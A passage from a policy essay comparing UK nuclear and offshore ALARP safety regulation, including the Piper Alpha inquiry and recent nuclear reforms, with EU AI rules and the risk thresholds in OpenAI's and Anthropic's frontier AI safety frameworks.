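Burges Salmon reports a broad welcome from the nuclear industry. Prospect, a trade union with members in the sector, also called for action in its response, *Time to stop talking and start acting* (2025). ONR (2025), replying to the Taskforce's interim report, agreed that companies should challenge its judgements and said it was looking for ways to assure them that doing so would not cause delay. A safety engineer who works on nuclear control systems wrote in Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition* that the interim report made some valid points.

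Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, energy policy researchers at the University of Sussex, are much more critical. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the reforms rest on assumption, play down safety risks and include no comparison of nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. That comparison matters for ALARP because the Taskforce counts delay to a reactor as a cost on the grounds that gas would fill the gap. The cost is smaller if wind or solar power could fill it instead.

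The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle. In its March 2026 response, it promised an expert panel to define tolerable and broadly acceptable risk for the nuclear sector by June, and regulations to clarify proportionality by the end of the year. It also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth, and to create a Nuclear Commission by summer 2028 that can settle disagreements between regulators. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* notes that the Commission needs an Act of Parliament.

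The government has barred the panel from reconsidering the legal dose limits, HSE's general boundaries for tolerable risk, or the assumption that harm is proportional to dose. The 0.02 mSv figure comes from combining that assumption with HSE's lower boundary, so the panel can recommend a different figure only if it decides that ONR should not combine them in this way.

In a statement published by UK Parliament, ministers have also promised to clarify proportionality without reducing protection for workers or the public. This promise is hard to reconcile with the Taskforce's recommendation. If the new wording lets companies refuse measures that the law now requires, it will reduce protection at those sites. Otherwise, it will mainly reassure companies that already do more than the law requires, which could still save a lot of money, as the example of the filters suggests.

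By December 2026, the clearest changes were in ONR's guidance. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new advice in June that aims to make safety cases practical tools for the people who run a plant. In a later policy, ONR tells inspectors that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) announced an eight-week consultation, which opened in July, on a new edition of the Safety Assessment Principles, with the final version due in December. In the draft, ONR (2026) replaces "numerical targets" with "risk indicators" and Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". The new name better describes an Objective's purpose. Whether companies will stop treating the figures as requirements depends on how inspectors react when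 a company stops reducing a risk that is still above one of them.

The legal changes are behind schedule. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. Until the law changes, companies must still show gross disproportion.

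Regulators and companies have begun to work more closely together. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes a forum in which senior figures from government, industry and regulation try to change the habits that cause needless delay. In November the forum sent the Chancellor a reply, which nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call* (2026) presents as the first collective one from industry and regulators. Cooperation may well prevent disputes like the one over the fuel pool. But ONR also has to be willing to refuse the companies it now signs letters with, and the history of offshore safety shows what can happen when a regulator has divided loyalties.

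### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's inquiry

In 1988 the Department of Energy was responsible both for offshore safety and for getting oil and gas out of the North Sea. On 6 July that year, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha platform removed a safety valve from a pump and fitted a metal plate over the opening. When another pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first pump without knowing the valve was missing. Gas condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid, leaked and exploded.

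Several weaknesses turned the explosion into a disaster. The walls around the equipment could resist fire but not a blast. Nearby platforms continued to send oil into a shared pipeline, which fed the flames, and high-pressure gas pipelines then burst. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters that could not land, and died there as it filled with smoke. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

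An inspector had visited the platform weeks before. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that the department's inspections were too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The missing valve was a failure of the permit system, through which one shift tells the next what work is in progress. An inspector who ticks off equipment can easily miss such a failure. Cullen therefore wanted each operator to analyse its whole installation, including how people managed it, and to submit the analysis to a regulator able to judge it.

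Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. They included safety cases, goal-setting rules in place of detailed ones, and a temporary refuge on each installation where people could shelter from a fire until they could escape. Cullen also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE, which took over in 1991. The Taskforce heard a similar concern in 2025 about ONR reporting to a department that promotes nuclear power. It found no clear solution and made no recommendation on it.

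Three sets of regulations have put the safety case into law:

- **1992:** every installation needed an accepted safety case. Existing installations had until November 1995.
- **2005:** operators no longer had to resubmit the whole case every three years. They had to review it thoroughly at least every five years instead, and to notify HSE of a new design at an early stage.
- **2015:** the UK carried out an EU directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, where 11 people died in 2010. Safety cases now also had to cover major harm to the environment.

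HSE now assesses these cases with the government's offshore environmental regulator. The 2005 regulations still apply to installations in inland waters such as estuaries.

### What an accepted safety case means

An offshore safety case must demonstrate that the company's management system is adequate to comply with the law, and that the company has proper arrangements for audit, has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and has evaluated the risks and taken, or will take, the measures needed to control them. Major accidents include a fire or explosion that kills or seriously injures someone, the collapse of the structure, and a helicopter crash on the platform. Independent specialists must also check the equipment most important to safety, such as gas detectors and shut-off valves.

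The company must submit the case well before it plans to start, and running the installation without an accepted case is an offence. A material change, such as adding a new process that handles gas, requires a revised case and a new acceptance. The company must also follow the procedures in its case, so a company that promises weekly tests but does them monthly may be breaking the law even if nothing goes wrong.

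HSE's inspectors assess ALARP as a team. For installations where an accident could kill many people, HSE expects them to meet the operator in person to discuss what else it could do to reduce risk. They consider the risk to each individual separately from the risk of many deaths at once, and the operator has to adopt a measure if either risk justifies it. Most assessments lead to questions and revisions, so an operator may change its plans several times before HSE formally accepts the safety case.

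Acceptance means that HSE is satisfied with the operator's approach to identifying and controlling its risks. It does not certify that the installation is safe or transfer responsibility to HSE. In September 2003, two workers died after a gas release inside a leg of Shell's Brent Bravo platform. HSE had accepted the platform's safety case, but Shell was still responsible for safety, and a court fined it £900,000.

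### The offshore numbers

Offshore operators have traditionally used two numerical limits. The risk of death for any individual worker should be below 1 in 1,000 a year, which is HSE's general limit for workers. The chance that an accident makes the temporary refuge unusable before people have had time to escape should also be below 1 in 1,000 a year. Risks below either limit must still be ALARP.

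The limit for the refuge is fairly loose. An installation exactly at the limit would have about a 2.5% chance of losing its refuge over 25 years. If 200 installations were all at the limit, one would lose its refuge every five years on average. If the loss of a refuge killed 100 people, the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would be ten times the frequency that HSE's criterion for large accidents allows. Some people might survive because they had already left by lifeboat, but here too most of the risk reduction has to come from the ALARP duty.

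Suppose a platform with 100 people on board has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of losing its refuge, and that such an accident would kill half of them. Better fire protection would halve the chance. If the platform has 20 years left, the improvement would avert an expected 0.25 deaths, worth £500,000 at £2 million per death. With a disproportion factor of 5, the operator must spend up to £2.5 million. If the platform has only four years left, the limit falls to £500,000. The remaining life matters in the North Sea because many installations there are near the end of their planned lives. An operator that rejects an improvement because few years remain, then extends the platform's life, has underestimated the benefit, so ONR's insistence on a fixed closing date is sensible offshore too.

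Few decisions need a sum like this. The industry body Oil & Gas UK published guidance in 2014 that helps operators choose a method by how familiar and uncertain the decision is:

- **Type A:** the risk is well understood and the work is routine. The operator follows good practice, for instance by fitting a standard type of gas detector.
- **Type B:** good practice does not cover every aspect, or there is some uncertainty. The operator adds engineering analysis, which may include estimates of risk and of costs and benefits, as it might when it installs new equipment in a crowded part of an old platform.
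- **Type C:** the technology is new, the uncertainty is large, or the consequences could be very serious. The operator takes a precautionary approach, with cautious assumptions and a preference for safer options even where the numbers do not prove that they are needed.

HSE takes a similar view of precaution. It invokes the precautionary principle if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, however unlikely, and if the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule a measure out. A good reason requires evidence or at least a plausible account of how the harm would come about. HSE also expects operators to adopt new safety technology unless they can show unequivocally that its cost is grossly disproportionate.

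The weakness of the industry's scheme is that the operator classifies its own decisions. Calling a decision Type A saves a lot of analysis, and a company that has done something many times may still regard it as routine after the conditions have changed. The regulator checks these classifications, but only for decisions that reach it.

### Has the offshore regime reduced accidents?

No fire or explosion on a British offshore installation has killed anywhere near as many people since Piper Alpha in 1988. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safety regime works, because such disasters are rare under any system. If one happened every 25 years on average, there would still be about a 30% chance of none in 30 years.

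Smaller accidents provide more data. Cullen's inquiry led to a national database of oil and gas leaks, the kind of event that began the disaster, and serious leaks have become much less common since the 1990s. Safety cases probably contributed, since they required operators to find out where leaks could start and what would happen next. But the industry also installed better valves and detectors, ran its own campaigns against leaks, and later produced less oil and gas from fewer wells, so it is hard to isolate the effect of safety cases.

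HSE's own inspections revealed a serious limit of the regime, which is that an installation could have an accepted safety case while some of its equipment had deteriorated below the performance the document described. Between 2004 and 2007, in a programme known as KP3, inspectors examined the condition of about 100 installations with accepted safety cases. They found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment, and senior managers who did not monitor that maintenance well enough. Low oil prices had earlier encouraged companies to spend less on maintenance, and a safety case does not remove that incentive.

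Some dangers to offshore workers also lie largely outside the operator's safety case. For example, aviation rules govern whether a helicopter is fit to fly. In 2009 a helicopter returning from an oil platform crashed into the North Sea, killing all 16 people on board.

On this evidence, the regime probably made major accidents less likely, mainly where inspectors went offshore and checked that the company did what it had written. Nuclear safety cases have the same problem on a different scale. The Taskforce found that many had become so long and technical that they might no longer serve their purpose, because the people who run the plant cannot find what matters.

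### A regulator that can refuse

In both industries the company must argue that it meets the test, so it cannot later defend itself by saying that an inspector failed to ask for a precaution. The regulators publish their numerical benchmarks in advance, so a company cannot choose an easier limit after seeing its results. An outside body can reject the company's argument before the danger begins, while the company can still change the design.

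The power to refuse also explains much of the Taskforce's complaint. A company losing money while it waits has a strong reason to offer whatever it thinks the inspectors want, even if the law does not require it. Without the power to refuse, though, the company could start first and argue afterwards, when stopping would cost it far more. How well the system works depends on whether inspectors can tell a weak argument from a strong one and will accept the strong one promptly. The Taskforce found that both regulators and companies are short of people with this kind of experience.

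## What would ALARP ask of an AI provider that the Code does not?

ALARP would add two requirements to those in the Code. A regulator, not the provider, would set the upper limit on risk. And even if its model was within that limit, the provider would have to add every safeguard unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed.

The second demand would have changed the outcome for Alder, the invented provider from the earlier sections. Alder's cyber risk was within the limit it had set, so the Code allowed it to leave out a further check on customers that would have cost €200,000 a year. ALARP would require the check, because even on the lowest estimate it saves €500,000 a year, two and a half times its cost.

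| | The Code | UK safety law and regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | What the model can do, in tiers, with an estimate of harm in numbers or words | Mainly the yearly chance of death, for one person and for many at once |
| Outside limit | None: the provider writes and justifies its own criteria | The regulator's figures, a few of which are law |
| Reduction below the limit | No explicit duty | Required until the cost is grossly disproportionate |
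| Cost of safeguards | No stated role in the acceptance test | Counts, with a bias towards safety |
| Benefits of the activity | No stated role in the acceptance test | Help society decide what to tolerate, but do not excuse a company from a precaution |
| Uncertainty | A safety margin that the provider chooses | Cautious assumptions, sensitivity studies and a burden of proof on the company |

The first row matters because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, capability thresholds are proxies for risk and often leave out the circumstances that turn a capability into harm. Two models with the same biology score pose very different risks if one is available only to a few hospital laboratories and anyone can download the other.

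### How much of ALARP does "state of the art" supply?

The Code's nearest equivalent to UK good practice is its requirement for the state of the art. As written, this is the higher standard, since it goes beyond best practice, which HSE already treats as more than the law requires. The standard also rises over time. The text in Zacherl's edition requires a provider to reassess its Framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and to keep it at least state of the art. If researchers find a better way to test for biological risk, every signatory has to bring its own practice up to that level, much as a nuclear operator has to compare an old plant with modern standards.

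However, safeguards need only be "appropriate", so a provider could measure a danger with the newest methods and control it with ordinary ones.

It is also unclear who decides what the state of the art is, whereas UK regulators decide which standards they recognise as good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, found the Commission's definition of "state of the art" in a draft request for AI standards vague to the point of being circular. They could not tell whether standards were supposed to match the state of the art or to determine it. They also noted that Google had announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI. If the leading companies all accept more risk, a standard based on their practice becomes weaker. The Code's definition gives some protection because it includes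 research as well as industry practice, so a safeguard that academics had shown to work might count even if no company used it.

A standard based on the newest methods also takes no account of cost. It may leave out Alder's cheap, unremarkable check on customers, yet include a safeguard because it is new, even if it is very expensive and has only a tiny benefit. ALARP requires the cheap check but not the expensive safeguard. Under the Code's recital on proportionality, Alder might not have to adopt the expensive safeguard either.

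### The AI Act's own test for high-risk systems

The AI Act does contain a duty to keep reducing risk, but it applies to a different class of products, "high-risk AI systems", such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a university place or a public service. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must ensure that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and control those it cannot eliminate. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it set in advance.

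Article 9 therefore requires both that the risk be acceptable and that the provider has done enough to reduce it, while the Code requires only that the risk be acceptable. Oddly, this means a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has an explicit duty to keep reducing risk, but the developer of the far more capable model inside that software can stop, under the Code, once the risk meets the developer's own criteria.

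The duty does not apply yet. It will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Some high-risk rules will not apply until 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace this wording to the rules for medical devices, but the proposal left out those rules' definition, which says that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance between benefit and risk. In 2010 the Commission had also objected to a medical standard that treated "as far as possible" as nearly equivalent to ALARP, and it later became clear that manufacturers had to reduce every risk regardless of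 economic considerations. Certification bodies complained that nobody knew where to stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

That last detail is good evidence against a rule that forbids companies to consider cost, because they consider it anyway and the regulator no longer sees the calculation.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, under which risks would have been "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They took the meaning of "reasonably" from the law of negligence, which considers how likely and serious a harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths, but no country has one because it would make cars nearly useless.

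A reasonableness test goes further than ALARP by considering a product's usefulness. Suppose a filter blocks dangerous questions about biology and also stops some vaccine researchers from getting answers. On HSE's approach, Alder could count its own lost sales as a cost of the filter, but the loss to medicine would be a matter for the government. Under a reasonableness test, Alder could count both. This is fairer to useful products, but it also gives the company another uncertain quantity to exaggerate.

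Fraser and Bello y Villarino take seriously the objections that engineers have no special authority to trade people's rights against costs, and that companies gain by settling doubts in favour of cheaper options. In response, they would give safety more weight than cost and involve regulators and the people affected. They suggest ALARP as a possible "third way" between the positions of the Commission and the Parliament. ALARP gives safety this extra weight, and its disproportion factor can rise with the risk, which they think suits a technology whose worst harms are unlikely but very grave.

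The final Act drew on both sides. It adopted "technically feasible" from the Parliament's draft, and it covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It did not adopt the words "reasonably judged". Ebers (2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the Act as requiring ALARP, and argues that providers of high-risk systems must reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate.

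Teichmann's reading is attractive but goes beyond the text of Article 9. The *Edwards* test separates what is reasonably practicable from what is physically possible, and "technically feasible" seems closer to physically possible. A court could soften the duty, since Article 9 also mentions an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures. But nothing in the article expressly allows a provider to stop adding measures once their burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk they would avert.

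### Pricing a safeguard against a biological attack

Suppose Alder is about to release a model that is very good at biology. Each year, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody will use the model to start an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. A safeguard would remove this chance.

- Deaths averted: 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 a year
- Value of the benefit, at £2 million a death: £20 million a year
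- Most Alder must spend, with a disproportion factor of 10: £200 million a year

If the safeguard costs £50 million a year, ALARP requires it. But nobody knows that the chance is 1 in 10,000. Suppose experts' estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

| Yearly chance of the outbreak | Expected deaths a year | Value of the safeguard | Most Alder must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | £0.2 million | £2 million |
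| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | £20 million | £200 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | £2 billion | £20 billion |

A lack of statistics on past failures need not make the calculation worthless. Nuclear engineers have no record of frequent large accidents either, so they build their estimates from the failure rates of individual parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes something similar for AI. The researchers break a harm into a scenario with several steps and estimate each step as it would be without language models, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports. At least one specialist reviews each scenario, and the researchers then estimate how much the models add to the risk.

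This is better than a single guess, because a reviewer can dispute one step without rejecting the rest. But there have been few biological attacks to study, whereas engineers can observe thousands of pumps, so the range for Alder's model might stay very wide even after careful work.

Even a wide range of estimates settles some decisions. A safeguard that costs £150,000 a year is worth having even on the lowest estimate, before applying any disproportion factor. One that costs £50 million is required on the central estimate but not on the lowest. Alder could not refuse it just by choosing the lowest estimate. It would have to show that this estimate was reliable, and with so little evidence it would probably fail. For AI, then, it is much easier to show by this calculation that a cheap safeguard is required than that an expensive one is not.

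### Alder's outbreak and the nuclear target

Alder's central estimate also exceeds the nuclear limits. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, ONR draws the line between tolerable and unacceptable risk at 1 in 100,000 a year. Alder's outbreak is ten times as likely and would kill a thousand times as many people. If the limit were scaled in proportion to deaths, it would be 1 in 100 million a year for 100,000 deaths. Without the safeguard, Alder's central estimate is 10,000 times that scaled limit, and even its lowest estimate is 100 times the limit.

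The risk to any one person, though, is tiny. If all the victims were among the EU's 450 million people, each person would have about a 1 in 45 million chance of dying this way in a year. That is well inside HSE's broadly acceptable region, so a regulator who considered only individual risk would accept the model.

The nuclear target does not transfer directly to AI, because ONR wrote it for a single site. Hundreds of millions of people may use one model, so comparing it with one power station is harsh, and a whole industry might be a fairer comparison. But if twenty developers each only just met a limit of 1 in 100 million, the total risk would be about twenty times that limit. A regulator would have to set a total limit for the industry and divide it among developers.

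A power station also stays in place for decades, while Alder replaces its model every few months. If the limit applied to each version separately, Alder could stay within it by dividing its risk among several versions. The limit would therefore have to cover everything the provider has in use.

Finally, the scaling rule extends ONR's figure to a disaster a thousand times larger, a size it was never meant for. Together, these points could justify a limit ten or even a hundred times looser, but it would take much more to make a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths look tolerable.

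### Attackers who adapt

The outbreak in the example is an attack, and ONR does not use numerical targets for attacks because attackers adapt. Someone blocked by a filter may rephrase the question or try another model, so a fixed failure rate makes less sense.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows that researchers can still model how AI could change the risk of a cyberattack. It defines each scenario by the kind of attacker, the target and the method. In one, criminals break into a small company through its internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt its data for ransom. The researchers use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to estimate how such an attack would go without AI, and then adjust the estimates for the steps where AI would help. The result can show a provider which steps most need a safeguard.

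Attackers' response to the safeguard is harder to estimate. If we guess that half the attackers stopped by Alder's filter will succeed with another company's model instead, the filter would prevent only half as much harm, and our estimate of its value would fall from £20 million to £10 million a year.

But ALARP does not depend on this calculation. UK companies mostly meet it by following good practice, and a regulator could base good practice for AI on the government's assessment of the threat, as ONR does for security. A regulator can require a nuclear site to have a fence without calculating the chance of a burglary. It could likewise require every provider of a model with a certain level of capability in biology to monitor for dangerous requests.

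### When the worst case has no upper bound

Some people worry that advanced AI could kill everybody. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that if a release had even a negligible chance of doing so, the severity in a risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They recommend addressing this problem with ALARP, under which the "risk owner" (whoever is responsible for the risk) could release the system once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

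This does not solve the problem as it stands, because if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount and no cost can be disproportionate. The calculation needs a finite value for the harm. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, at £2 million each, the loss would be £16 quadrillion. Removing a 1 in a billion yearly chance of that loss would be worth £16 million a year, and removing a 1 in a million yearly chance would be worth £16 billion a year. The result then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

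A limit is more useful here than weighing cost against risk, because UK regulators can rule out an activity whose risk exceeds the limit, however much it would cost to stop. HSE's approach to precaution helps with speculative risks, because the mere possibility of harm is not enough to block a release without a plausible account of how the harm would come about.

Feakins and colleagues are more convincing on how to reduce risk. They complain that in most safety cases for advanced AI, developers argue at the point of release that tests found nothing dangerous. Nobody would accept that an aircraft was safe because it had not crashed in testing. They want developers to begin with the design, eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the others, and record why they accept the remaining risk. For biological weapons, a developer would first remove what dangerous material it could from the training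 data. Because the data is too large to remove all of it, the developer would then train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further protection against those that still get through.

The Code lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard, but does not require a provider to consider it before relying on an output filter. Under ALARP, Alder would have to start with the safest option and justify choosing a less safe one.

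### People who get nothing from the model

Most victims of an outbreak would have had no say in Alder's decision, and many would never have used its model. It seems unfair to weigh Alder's costs against their lives at all. UK regulators face the same problem with people who live near a chemical works, and respond mainly by setting a stricter limit on risk to the public than on risk to workers.

The stricter limit does not help in this case, since a risk of 1 in 45 million is far below it. AI can spread a large danger across so many people that each person's risk falls below any individual limit. Protection would have to come from a limit on disasters that kill many people at once. Britain's general criterion for such disasters rests on the political decision about Canvey Island, and nobody has made a comparable decision for AI.

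### Harms that nobody can count in deaths

UK safety law also covers injuries and environmental damage, and a provider can price most cyberattacks in euros. But there is no accepted price for a distorted election. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify.

For these harms, ALARP would have to rely on good practice and on asking what more the company could do. This is still useful. If Alder could stop new accounts from sending thousands of automated political messages a day at almost no cost, it would not need to put a monetary value on democracy to know that it should. ALARP gives little guidance in harder cases, where a safeguard costs a lot or restricts legitimate speech.

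*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues that thresholds should cover small harms that add up, as well as single catastrophes. A million frauds of €500 each cost €500 million, but a regulator who looked only for disasters would overlook each one.

### When rival models already pose the same risk

Developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it adds little to the danger that already exists. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline, such as a world with only the models already on the market. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses marginal risk to assess open-weight models, which anybody can download. If such a model provides only what people can already get cheaply and easily elsewhere, its added risk is minimal.

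This is partly true. If a rival's unfiltered model is just as good at biology, Alder's filter may save nobody. But the framework warns that a comparison on the day of release does not show how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain an open model and weaken its protections. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

A bigger problem is that the baseline moves. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk grows without anybody noticing. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it, every developer can call the increase small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. European transport regulation also has a comparison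 rule, known by its French initials as GAMAB, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

The two papers on quantitative modelling avoid the drift in another way, by using a world without AI assistance as their baseline. This works for crimes that people already commit. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control has no such baseline, because it cannot happen in a world without AI.

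Every company can also use marginal risk as an excuse for not adding safeguards. Suppose ten developers sell equally capable models, and safeguards on all ten would remove the £20 million risk. Each can truthfully say that its own safeguard would remove almost no risk while the other nine models have none. If all ten refuse for this reason, the whole risk remains. Good practice solves this problem because it applies to every company. A British factory owner cannot justify leaving a machine unguarded by pointing out that the factory next door has done the same.

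The Code allows the marginal argument in places. Its easier route for similar models depends on a comparison with an existing model. It also exempts a model from the cybersecurity commitment if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. The same argument is weaker for safeguards against misuse, because many people who could misuse a chatbot would not know how to run a downloaded model. In the acceptance test, the provider must judge the risks "stemming from the model", but the Code does not specify whether the provider may subtract the risks that other models already pose.

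### Explicit limits, ALARP or both?

Much recent research argues for a stated limit on risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticises AI companies' safety policies for having no well-defined risk tolerance and no quantitative or even semi-quantitative assessment. Stelling and colleagues want a company to state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, separately from the capability levels that trigger its safeguards. They argue that a company that releases a model is already applying some tolerance, even if it has not written it down, which is a good answer to the objection that the science is too young for a stated limit.

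Other industries have set explicit risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also favours explicit thresholds, but acknowledges that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe involve debatable assumptions.

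*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget that limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute to the system's risk. It defines risk as the expected harm from the system over a given period. The risk can change with the data, the computing power or the conditions of use, so a provider that gave an old model new tools would have to check the budget again. The Code has no method for adding up separate risks, and a budget of this kind could supply one. But a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of 100,000 deaths has the same expected harm as ten deaths every year. UK regulators regard the first as much worse, so the budget would need a separate limit for disasters.

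Feakins and colleagues are unusual in recommending ALARP for the most advanced AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the test to complex models, including neural networks, in safety-critical engineering, by comparing the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs with the benefits of using the model. Such engineering is an easier case than Alder's, because an engineer who wants a neural network to help inspect a bridge knows which bridge it is and what happens if the model is wrong, while Alder cannot list everything its customers will do.

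The UK system combines a limit on risk with a duty to reduce it, and each group is largely asking for a different one of these. Alder could leave out its €200,000 check if there were only a limit. Under a duty to reduce risk with no limit, it could release the biology model without protection if the safeguard cost £5 billion a year, because that is 250 times the benefit on the central estimate. The 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths would remain.

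The duty to reduce risk would be easier to introduce first, because nobody has to agree on a number. The AI Office could ask each provider to list the safeguards it considered and rejected, with the cost of each and the reason for rejecting it. Alder would then have to explain in writing why it left out the extra check on customers.

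## What acceptance criteria have AI providers written, and how have they used them?

Alder, the invented provider in the earlier sections, would accept the risk of a very damaging cyberattack only if the chance of one was below 0.5% a year. OpenAI's public framework for the Code and Anthropic's main safety policy describe what a dangerous model could do and, in places, how bad the harm would be, but they do not state how likely the harm may be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

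### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and it also serves as the safety framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI kept its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

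Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, for the Californian law and "other regulatory requirements". The framework has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for sabotage and loss of control. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the current version took effect on 8 July. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. For Anthropic, they used an earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* because they found it more comprehensive than the compliance framework.

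The AI Office supervises how a company meets its legal duties. But in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its voluntary policy, which the company can rewrite with its board's approval.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Both companies have one threshold for models that help beginners and a higher one for models that help or replace experts. OpenAI also has a bottom tier for models that add little to what people can already look up.

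| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for beginners | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Help for experts | An expert could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could produce a threat by itself with laboratory equipment | The model could replace one of the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
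| Tests | Performance levels set in advance but left out of the summary | Left open |
| Safeguards | Not listed by tier | Filters, access controls, constant attempts to break the safeguards, and security controls, with wider coverage at the higher threshold |
| What is acceptable afterwards | Remaining risk "within acceptable levels" | A strong argument that misuse has not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
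| Severity of harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | For new weapons, harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Probability of harm | None | None |

The fixed baselines are a strength because they do not change as models improve. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests comparing the help a model gives with new weapons to the help available in a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

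OpenAI's thresholds are harder to measure than METR's cyber tier, which a model reaches by solving eight-hour hacking challenges half the time. Two testers could easily disagree about whether a beginner had received "meaningful" help. OpenAI uses test scores mainly to rule out a tier. If a model scores too high for that, the company considers further evidence, such as outside experts' opinions, and makes a "holistic judgment". The Code requires measurable tiers, so the full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office needs more detail than the public summary.

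HSE's criterion for large industrial accidents starts at 50 deaths, the same figure OpenAI uses, but it also includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI defines the accident without giving a frequency. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, so it should have estimates to compare with a limit if it set one.

The strong argument in the table is what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. The company lists its own plans separately. It expects to meet the recommendation for models that help beginners make known weapons. For models that help experts make new ones, it promises to use its existing protections more widely but does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation. Meeting it would probably require security against much stronger attackers. Anthropic could therefore release a more dangerous model with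 weaker protection than it thinks the industry needs.

### Hacking, manipulation and loss of control

OpenAI's middle cyber tier covers models that remove the bottlenecks for small groups of attackers, for example by automating a whole operation against a "reasonably hardened" target. A model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, but a tester would first have to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened" and how many systems are "many".

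Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, finds this odd. He understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with it in practice. The compliance framework covers hacking, so the omission matters more for Anthropic's public reasoning than for its legal position.

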